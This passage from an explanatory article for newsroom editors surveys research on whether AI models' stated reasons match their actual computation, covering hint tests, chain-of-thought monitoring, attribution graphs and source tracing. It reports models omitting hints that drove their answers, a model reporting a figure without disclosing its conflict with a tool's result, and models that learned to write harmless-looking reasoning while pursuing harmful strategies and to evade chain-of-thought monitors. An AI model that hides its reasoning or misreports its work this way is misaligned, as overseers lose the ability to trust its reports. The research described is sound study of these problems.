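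Chen and colleagues tested newer reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, which might lead them to disclose more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent, according to Barez and colleagues. In one example, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model calculated a cosine of 0.8, noted that 4/5 is also 0.8, and concluded that the answer was 4.

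Barez and colleagues wrote that models' explanations "almost never" mentioned a hint's influence, which is an overstatement if one model's did so 39 percent of the time. The rate also depends on the test. Chua and Evans, whose results Barez and colleagues cite, found that DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the special training in reasoning. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

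Multiple-choice questions create another difficulty, because a model can guess the hinted option. It would then be right not to give the hint as its reason. Researchers can correct for guessing, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, doubts that Anthropic's correction works in all cases.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the cases that a hint test flagged as unfaithful passed other tests of faithfulness. The distinction is reasonable, since any short account of a long computation leaves things out, but some omissions matter a great deal to a newsroom. If a reporter gives a model a press release and a spreadsheet, and the model takes its figure from the press release but describes only the spreadsheet in its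 explanation, an editor who relies on that explanation will check the wrong document.

### Editing the input

If a model's stated reason is correct, changing the thing it names should change the answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested this by having each model make the change itself. The procedure has three steps:

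1. The model labels a text. For example, it might label the film review "The plot drags, but the acting is wonderful" as positive.
2. The model edits the text as little as possible so that its own label would change. It might replace "wonderful" with "wooden".
3. The researchers give the edited text back to the model as a new input. If the label is now negative, the edit counts as faithful.

The researchers ran this test on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with about 1 billion to more than 70 billion weights. One task used film reviews, and the other asked whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models changed their own labels far more often. Each doubling in size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of successful edits, after the researchers controlled for the task, the model family and the prompt. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion weights takes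 about six doublings, which would add more than 70 points, so the trend can't continue much further before the share reaches 100 percent.

Larger models also made more of their edits in the passages that people had marked as important. But an explanation can match human reasoning more closely and still be less faithful to the model's behaviour. When the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and matched the human markings better, which made the explanations more plausible. They were also less faithful, because the edits changed the label less often.

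A successful edit is also limited evidence of why the model gave its original answer. The model has the target label when it writes the edit, and almost any competent reader would call a film with wooden acting worse than one with wonderful acting. A large model might pass because it can write and recognise clear negative reviews, whatever led it to call the original positive. Kalyvas and colleagues describe the edits as useful evidence about behaviour, not as direct access to a model's reasoning. They tested only tasks with two possible answers, so the results may not apply to a model that drafts a news story.

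### Corrupting the written reasoning

Researchers can also keep the question the same and change the chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues deleted steps or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, a model might write that 144 = 12 × 12 and conclude that the square root of 144 is 12. If it still answers 12 after a researcher deletes the first statement, it did not need that step.

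This result is hard to interpret because a model can often reach an answer in several ways. It may have memorised the square root and also be able to calculate it. The written step could fairly describe one of these methods, even though the other is enough to produce the answer when the step is missing.

The test also penalises models for being good at a task. A large model that can answer an easy question without written steps will give the same answer when those steps are damaged, and the test will count that as unfaithfulness. Lanham and colleagues compared models with 810 million to 175 billion weights and found that the one with 13 billion depended most on its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examined whether this pattern holds for other models, and its title refers to the problem.

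If the answer does change, the written reasoning influenced it, but so may something the reasoning leaves out, such as the professor's opinion. Barez and colleagues also describe models that correct mistakes without mentioning them. For a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12, a model might calculate the longest side as 16, then write a few lines later that it is adding the side of length 13. Its final answer, a perimeter of 30, is correct, but a reader who followed the written steps would get 33.

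### Reports about the model's own state

Models also write statements about themselves, such as "I'm uncertain" or "I feel more confident now". In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether such reports stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, citing a new problem each time. At each step, the models had to rate their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

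The models could use a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning them to a neutral baseline. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although the task was still impossible and none of the 200 runs succeeded. A second tool, described in neutral terms as a system check, had much less effect. In two of the four models, the drop persisted even after Szeider told them to ignore such language and report only their progress.

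Szeider does not claim that the ratings measure feelings. The reports may be unfaithful, or they may accurately reflect some internal state that the tool's description can alter. Either way, they did not track progress on the task. A newsroom tool that returned the message "fact-check complete" might similarly raise a model's stated confidence. Szeider tested neither this nor the reasons models give for particular answers.

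### Reasons for answers about pictures

Models that answer questions about photographs can also describe what they saw, and developers often present this text as an explanation. Barez and colleagues cite systems for driving, recognising emotions in video and detecting rumours in short videos. Their developers call these systems explainable or interpretable because they write out reasons for their output. A picture editor also needs to know whether the output depended on the visual detail that the reason mentions.

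The editing test can be adapted to pictures. In the audit described earlier, Perplexity identified a flooded street as being in Spain and gave a car's number plate as one reason. A picture desk could blur the plate and ask again, then blur a patch of wall of the same size as a control. Suppose the model names Spain in 19 of 20 runs with the original photograph, in 18 with the wall blurred, and in 6 with the plate blurred. This would suggest that the plate influenced the answer, as the model had written.

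If the model still named Spain in 18 runs with the plate blurred, its stated reason might be false. Or the stucco walls and muddy water might have been enough on their own, as either the water or the cars were in the earlier heatmap example. Blurring the walls and the plate together would help show which explanation is right.

Another test is to ask the same question without attaching the photograph. If the model still describes a blue band on a number plate, it cannot have got that detail from the picture. A model might also recognise a widely published photograph from its training and then cite visual clues it did not use to identify the place. The desk could check for this with an unpublished photograph of the same street.

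In the Tow Center's audit, chatbots sometimes changed their verdict on a photograph when they got a screenshot of it. This was close to an accidental test of their reasons. The scene was identical, so a reason that referred only to the scene, such as odd shadows, could not explain the change.

The failures that Barez and colleagues catalogue come from text tasks, mainly multiple-choice questions and mathematics. They don't show how often the reasons a model gives for its answers about images are false, so a picture desk that relies on such reasons should run these tests on its own tool.

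### The dispute over chain of thought

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to make a model interpretable. They count a chain of thought as faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and the text includes all the relevant causes. They examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and estimated that 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher for some high-stakes uses, at 16 of 42 papers on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

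Barez and colleagues think a model's written explanation fails to match its calculations partly because the model carries out many of them in parallel, whereas the explanation presents one step after another. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer and calculate it at the same time, so a description of long division would cover only part of what happened. Researchers who traced one model's internal arithmetic found that it differed from the method the model described. Much of the other evidence comes from small models, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, and may not carry over fully to larger ones.

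In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) want to use a model's written reasoning differently, by having automated monitors read it and flag signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to sabotage a task. A monitor can do this even if the text leaves out much of the model's computation.

Korbak and colleagues' main argument concerns tasks that require many steps in sequence. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a word. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it back. A long enough calculation must therefore pass through the written text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Korbak and colleagues add that models learned from human writing, and so tend to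 use this text as people use language. They do not claim that the text contains all the relevant reasoning, and they accept that a model might conceal some of it.

METR tested the idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by giving models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. The models had to give a whole number rather than choose from a list of options, so a correct answer almost certainly meant the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues took several steps to work out. One was an email exchange containing a riddle about a donkey eating pasta, followed by the remark that the target answer was the riddle's solution plus 4.

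METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have worked out the clue without writing out its reasoning, and found only three in which the model plausibly hid both its use of the clue and the steps it took. METR's standard was looser than the one Chen and colleagues used, because it also accepted reasoning that showed all the main steps without mentioning the clue. If the clue was "7 + 8 × 2", a model could write that a dream had told it to multiply 8 by 2, then add 7, and still pass. A monitor would notice something wrong with that reasoning, but an editor who needed the source of the number would still not have it.

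METR also had another language model read the reasoning and judge whether a clue had influenced the answer. It identified 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of those that did not. Even with this error rate, most alarms would be false if misbehaviour were rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 used a hidden clue, the model would flag about 10 runs correctly and 38 wrongly. The researchers had also written an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them. They recognised that this prompt might have made the models mention clues more often than usual.

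The two camps' evidence is compatible. Written reasoning shows more about how a model reached its answer when the model needed that reasoning to get there, and the hints that models left out were mostly simple enough to use without writing anything down. Many newsroom tasks are also short, such as choosing a headline or deciding whether a quotation is relevant. An editor can therefore expect to learn more from the written steps of a long budget calculation than from a model's reason for preferring one headline.

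### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that present tests do not suit self-explanations. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an answer that changes after an edit may have changed by chance. Even a trivial edit, such as removing a comma, can alter the output. A model may also ignore the text and rely on what it learned in training. For example, it might still label a review as positive after someone has deleted every word that expresses an opinion. Artificial edits can also contain patterns that let a model pass the test without revealing its reasons.

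Researchers can deal with much of this by running each prompt many times and including harmless edits as a control. If the model in the tax example had already answered C in three of ten runs before the hint, the hint could account for only some of the nine C answers given with it. The test still works when a model ignores the text. If the model's explanation cites certain words but the model gives the same label without them, the explanation is probably wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues accept.

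Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that explanations also be judged by whether they help people make better decisions. A medical model, for example, could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, who could assess the model's reasons as arguments, whatever had produced them. An editor could similarly check a model's stated reason against a council's minutes. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal would still depend on the tests of faithfulness they criticise. That condition seems too strict for the editor, who would be acting on the minutes rather than the explanation.

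### Training models to give accurate reasons

The same tests can supply a training signal. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or phrase into a question and see whether the answer changes. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model, asked to choose between two motives, picks "to be helpful" over "to take credit". If Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model might choose "to take credit" instead. A faithful explanation of that answer would mention the secrecy.

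During training, the model receives a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed its answer or leaves out one that did not, and 0 otherwise. The researchers then measure the correlation, over many questions, between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it. Suppose the results for 100 questions are as follows.

| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation leaves it out |
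|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | 40 | 10 |
| Insertion did not change the answer | 10 | 40 |

The correlation is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.6

A perfect model would score 1. A model that mentioned every insertion would score 0, because its explanations would not show which insertions mattered.

Cheah and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion weights. Before training, both scored close to zero. After training, Llama scored 0.536 and Qwen 0.404 when the insertions were single neutral words. When the insertions were opinions, such as a statement that the user's teacher believed the answer was A, they scored 0.664 and 0.607. The improvement carried over well to new sets of questions but poorly to new kinds of insertion. Llama scored only 0.178 on opinions after training on single words, and Qwen showed no such transfer.

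The researchers also trained separate copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These copies became fairly good at this, but they still did not mention the influential insertions in their explanations. Their success is some evidence that models have information about what influenced them. But the copies may have learned only which words usually change an answer, without detecting anything about their own computation.

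The researchers recorded which insertions mattered before training the models and did not update the record afterwards. Training may have changed the models' answers, so part of the improvement could come from answers that shifted to fit the old record. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which lowers the risk of a false statement but gives the reader less to check.

In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a more general training rule. A developer takes a factor that the chain of thought presents as decisive, changes it in the prompt and runs the model again. The model scores 0 if the two answers fit the reasoning and −1 if they do not. The researchers warn that a model could learn to satisfy such rules with cautious, unhelpful answers that avoid contradiction, so developers would also have to reward useful answers.

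### Why written reasoning may become less informative

Training can also make a chain of thought less informative. If developers penalise a model for writing about bad behaviour, it may learn to stop writing about it without changing the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues found this when they based part of the reward on a monitor's reading of the reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies. Developers could also apply such pressure by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists the accidental leakage of written reasoning into the grading process as a threat.

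Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing anything down. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), which cites work by Google DeepMind and by Wang and colleagues, these advances already cast doubt on the future of monitoring chains of thought. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, similarly found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers had expected, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes, as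 the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

This weakens the case for relying on chain of thought, because Korbak and colleagues' argument applies only to tasks that a model cannot do without writing. METR ran its tests in 2025, and a newer model might solve the donkey riddle without any sign of the reasoning in its text.

Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training specifically for informative reasoning made chains of thought more useful to monitors and more faithful, even in models whose reasoning had already become less informative. It is uncertain whether those gains would survive further training, or hold in a model trying to avoid detection.

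## Tracing generated text to the model's internals and to its sources

An editor who asks where a generated sentence came from may want to know what happened inside the model or which documents supplied the content. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because a model can copy a vote count from the correct meeting minutes through a computation nobody understands, or take a figure from the wrong document and use it in arithmetic that researchers can follow step by step.

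### Splitting a model's activity into features

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or word fragment. The network's individual units, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

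To separate the concepts, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, the tool described earlier for image recognisers, which rewrites activity as a sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. For an activation x, it calculates

uᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

Here eᵢ is a list of weights that detects feature i, uᵢ is the feature's strength, vᵢ is the pattern it adds, and cᵢ and b are constants. The result x̂ is the reconstructed activation. Training adjusts all the weights, patterns and constants to reduce

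loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct the activation exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two patterns, or with a strength of 5 on the third alone. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single pattern, so training favours the single pattern. The dictionary has more patterns than the activation has numbers, so the method can separate concepts that share neurons.

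Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the loss does not reward features for being meaningful to people. As with image recognisers, people or software have to name the features afterwards. They can test a name by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new texts, but a wrong name can pass this test. For example, a feature labelled "council votes" might respond to any two numbers joined by "to", and nobody would notice the error until they tested the feature on other texts containing such pairs, such as football results.

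### Linking features into a graph

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to trace those links in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The procedure, which a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, sets out, has four main steps:

1. Researchers train a replacement for the parts of the model that process each word position. It resembles a sparse autoencoder and, for Haiku, had 30 million features.
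2. They run a prompt and record which features are active. They add "error nodes" for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce, and copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output word. With attention fixed, a direct contribution is the feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the link. A "Texas" feature with a strength of 2 and a link of 0.6 to "say Austin" would contribute 1.2.
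4. They remove nodes and links that contribute little, and group related features by hand.

The researchers gave Haiku the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also showed a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", active at the same time.

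The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. The researchers tested it by changing activity inside Haiku. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made Haiku produce other state capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" features made it produce words that were not capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and added "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

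These results are good evidence that the Texas step affected the answer. Šekrst and Geld note that the features still belong to the replacement model, but the answer comes from the original model, so a wrong graph would tend to predict effects that do not appear. However, some tests require unusually strong interventions. To make Haiku produce synonyms instead of antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues added features at six times their usual strength. This shows that the features can control the output, but it is weaker evidence of how much they do so in ordinary use.

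### A planned rhyme and an unreported method of addition

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the first word of the second line. Language models write one word or fragment at a time, and the researchers had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

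Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the ending and the words leading up to it. The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with the chosen word in 70 percent of cases. After a line about moonlight, for example, it wrote of a meadow's "verdant green". In the carrot couplet, making the change anywhere other than the line break had no effect. But the researchers found such planning features in only about half the poems they examined. The replacement model may have lacked features for the planned words in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan.

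The addition study compared a model's computation with the model's explanation of it. Haiku used two routes at once to add 36 and 59. One produced an estimate of roughly 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

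That is the method taught in schools, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in their training text, but learn to do arithmetic by a separate process. The example shows that a correct answer with a sensible explanation can come from a method other than the one the model describes, but it is one case in one model and does not show how often self-explanations are wrong.

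The same digit feature was active in academic references. For an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicted the year 1995 partly by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. A date in a generated reference can therefore come from addition, even though it looks copied from a catalogue.

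Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and acknowledged that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They chose the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying. An editor checking a disputed sentence could not choose the prompt, so the chance of a useful graph might well be lower.

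One reason for failure is that the original graphs leave out how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. Anthropic later published an extension that adds some of this information. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open software library that lets outside researchers use the method on models with public weights. Neuronpedia has published replications by researchers from five organisations. A newsroom cannot run the same tests on a closed commercial model because it does not have the weights.

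### Turning internal states into plain language

Reading an attribution graph takes training and time, so researchers have looked for methods that produce words directly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes these methods as particularly accessible to users.

An early method, the logit lens, applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activity into word probabilities to an earlier layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words, using the average effect that small changes in a layer's activity have on later activity. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), each pattern the J-lens finds is linked to a particular word, which the model does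 not have to write.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved version that discards noisy readings and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. All these lenses produce single words, so if "Texas" appeared in a readout, an editor could not tell from the word alone whether the model was using Texas as a step, treating it as the topic or about to reject it.

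Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One modified copy of the model turns an activation h into a written description. A second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation as ĥ. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and the researchers report the result as

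fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the description was no more useful than always guessing the average. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers repeated the rhyme study on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the descriptions at the line break again referred to a rabbit. They edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. In one run, the line then ended in "a ferocious mouse". This method worked only about half the time, and some of the altered lines made little sense.

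In a second case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A reader of the exchange would have assumed that the figure came from the tool. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

The method also helped developers fix a model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language, which led the developers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

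However, the descriptions often contain false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an online report on further experiments, found that for the Opus 4.6 system, claims about a text's theme were right 64 percent of the time, claims about named people or things 28 percent, and claims about details 24 percent. Researchers can check claims like these against the text, but they have no similar way to check claims about the model's beliefs.

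Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is the training goal. A description succeeds if the second copy can identify the activation from it, but a description can identify something without explaining it, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents.

The experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* support that objection. The researchers trained two systems on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, one starting from sensible descriptions and the other from deliberately false ones. The first reached a reconstruction score of 0.70 and the second 0.68, although 99.3 percent of the second system's claims were implausible. Even in the first system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent during the last stage of training. Both systems usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much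 of the reconstruction.

Training did remove some planted errors. When every starting description ended with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed, the statement disappeared within 100 rounds. The model was also small and dated, and Anthropic's systems make far more accurate claims, so the percentages may not apply to them. But the experiment shows that a description can get a good reconstruction score without being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for themes that recur across several words and to confirm them by another method.

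### Language models built to be readable

Another approach is to train a language model to have simpler internals from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron connected to only a few others. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could perform each of several simple tasks. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Removing them severely damaged performance, which is evidence that the model used them.

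At a given size, a model with fewer non-zero weights predicts text less well. The researchers also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in such models have a meaning people can describe, but that the models retain only "some" ability with language. They are useful for research but not for work such as drafting news stories.

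*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) builds a concept bottleneck, the design described earlier for image recognisers, into a language model. The model calculates scores for named concepts, such as "sport" or "business", before it chooses each word, and a user can raise or lower a score to change the text. A few named concepts cannot hold all the information needed to write a sentence, so the model also has a second, unnamed channel, which the researchers trained to avoid carrying information about the named concepts. Even if this training works perfectly, the concepts might show why a paragraph is about sport but not why it gives the match score as 3–1.

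### The dispute over whether this research will pay off

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*, argued that researchers should stop trying to explain models from their smallest parts upwards. They compared neural networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour people cannot reduce to a short list of mechanisms. They also thought that years of work had produced too little of practical use. They preferred to study broad patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as honesty.

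In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, a simple classifier trained on the model's raw activity did better. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) it announced a wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it could measure progress.

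One reply is that researchers had a sound aim but a flawed tool. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI company, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. People could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image recogniser. Cammarata found that 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret in versions with later design improvements. If language models are similar, researchers could study their neurons directly, without sparse autoencoders. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

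In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how useful single neurons are in practice. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The same kind of result had disappointed DeepMind, although the neurons here needed no training. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models.

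Fraser-Taliente and colleagues respond more directly to the complaint about usefulness. They gave automated auditors a model that researchers in an earlier study had deliberately trained to misbehave. Auditors with access to the plain-language descriptions found the root cause more often than those using other methods, even without seeing the training data. Because the researchers knew the true cause, the test did not depend on judging whether an explanation merely sounded right.

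Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms completely, but now concentrates on work likely to affect safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so inspecting their internals matters more.

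The sceptics have a strong case against expecting a complete account of a large model soon, since two prominent teams have moved away from that goal. But the evidence does not support giving up on studying internals altogether, because partial methods have already located faulty training data. So far, these methods have mainly helped developers looking for the cause of a recurring fault, and have hardly helped readers who want to know why a model wrote a particular sentence.

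### Finding the documents behind a passage

Source tracing links generated text to documents in the prompt, in search results or in the training data. The most practical method for a newsroom is context attribution, which traces text to documents supplied with the request. *ContextCite* (2024), by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, introduced one version. The software removes random sets of passages from the prompt and measures how likely the model is to write the same output. It then fits a simple formula to the results, much as LIME does for patches of a photograph.

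Suppose a reporter gives a model the minutes of a council meeting and a press release. The minutes record a vote of six to three, but the press release gives it as seven to two. The model writes "The council approved the plan by seven votes to two" and cites the minutes. The software calculates the probability of "seven votes to two" with each combination of documents. It then converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which suit a formula based on addition.

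| Documents in the prompt | Probability of "seven to two" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes and press release | 95.3% | 3.0 |
| Press release only | 94.3% | 2.8 |
| Minutes only | 10.0% | −2.2 |
| Neither | 8.3% | −2.4 |

The formula that fits these results is

log-odds = −2.4 + 0.2m + 5.2r

where m is 1 if the minutes are present and 0 if not, and r does the same for the press release. The press release raised the log-odds by 5.2 and the minutes by only 0.2, so the figure almost certainly came from the press release. The citation to the minutes is wrong both as an account of where the model got the figure and as support for it.

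A cited document can also support a sentence without being the one the model used. If the minutes had recorded seven to two as well, readers could have checked the vote against them, even if the model had taken the figure from the press release. Tracing would have been less informative, because if the software had removed either document, the model could still have found the figure in the other.

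When there are many passages, the software tests a sample of the possible combinations, and a few dozen runs can be enough. The software needs the probability that the model assigns to a fixed output, which some commercial services do not provide. The method identifies the sources that influenced the model, but a source may be wrong, as the press release is here, so the editor still has to find out what happened at the meeting.

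### Searching the training data

A model can also write something that appears in none of the documents a reporter supplied. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches trillions of words and word fragments of training text for exact matches with a model's output. It uses a suffix array, an alphabetical index of every position in the text. Each step of a search can halve the remaining part of the index, so four trillion positions require only about 42 steps. The system looks for the longest matching stretches and ranks the documents that contain them, giving more weight to rare words.

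An exact match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model took them from that document. The phrase "approved the plan by seven votes to two" could appear in reports about hundreds of councils other than the one in question. Rewording can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 fragments, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because each new name interrupted the match. A model's paraphrase of an agency report would probably be hard to trace for the same reason.

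Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how the output's probability would change if a training document counted slightly more or less:

influence = gₒ · H⁻¹g_d

Here g_d contains the slopes of the training document's log-probability with respect to the model's weights, and gₒ contains the same slopes for the output. H measures how sharply the training loss curves around the finished model. The influence is large when the weight changes that make the document more likely also make the output more likely.

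To illustrate the estimate, suppose a model has a single weight, the average of three training figures, 7, 7 and 4, so it predicts 6. The figure 4 has a slope of 4 − 6 = −2, and the curvature is 1. Removing that figure takes away a third of the training data, so the estimated change is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67, and the new prediction would be 6.67. Retraining on the other two figures gives 7. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because removing a third of the data is not a slight change.

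For a large model, one document is a tiny part of the data, but researchers can only approximate H. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). For larger models, the influential documents tended to share ideas with the output more than exact words, and the influence was usually spread over many documents. There may therefore be no single document that accounts for a given sentence.

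### What an editor can use today

| Output | Who can produce it | What a non-specialist can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph with intervention tests | Specialists with the model's weights | Evidence that a particular step affected one answer |
| Plain-language description of an internal state | Specialists with the model's weights | A lead to investigate, especially if the same theme recurs |
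| Context attribution | Anyone whose software can rerun the model and read its probabilities | Which supplied document to open first |
| Match with training text | Users of models whose training data is open to search | Whether the wording repeats existing text |
| Influence function | Developers with the weights and training data | What kinds of training text may have shaped the output |
| Citation written by the model | Any user | A place to start checking the claim |

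An editor can also do a rough version of context attribution by hand, without access to probabilities. In the council example, they could run the request ten times with both documents and ten times without the press release. If "seven to two" appeared nine times in the first set and once in the second, the press release would be the likely source of the error. The editor could then take the correct figure from the minutes and leave out the press release for the next draft.

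## Experiments with people who are not experts

The experiments described so far compare explanations with models, so they cannot show whether an editor or a reader would understand those explanations. Researchers test this by showing people explanations and recording what those people do next. They use four main measures, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four ways to measure success

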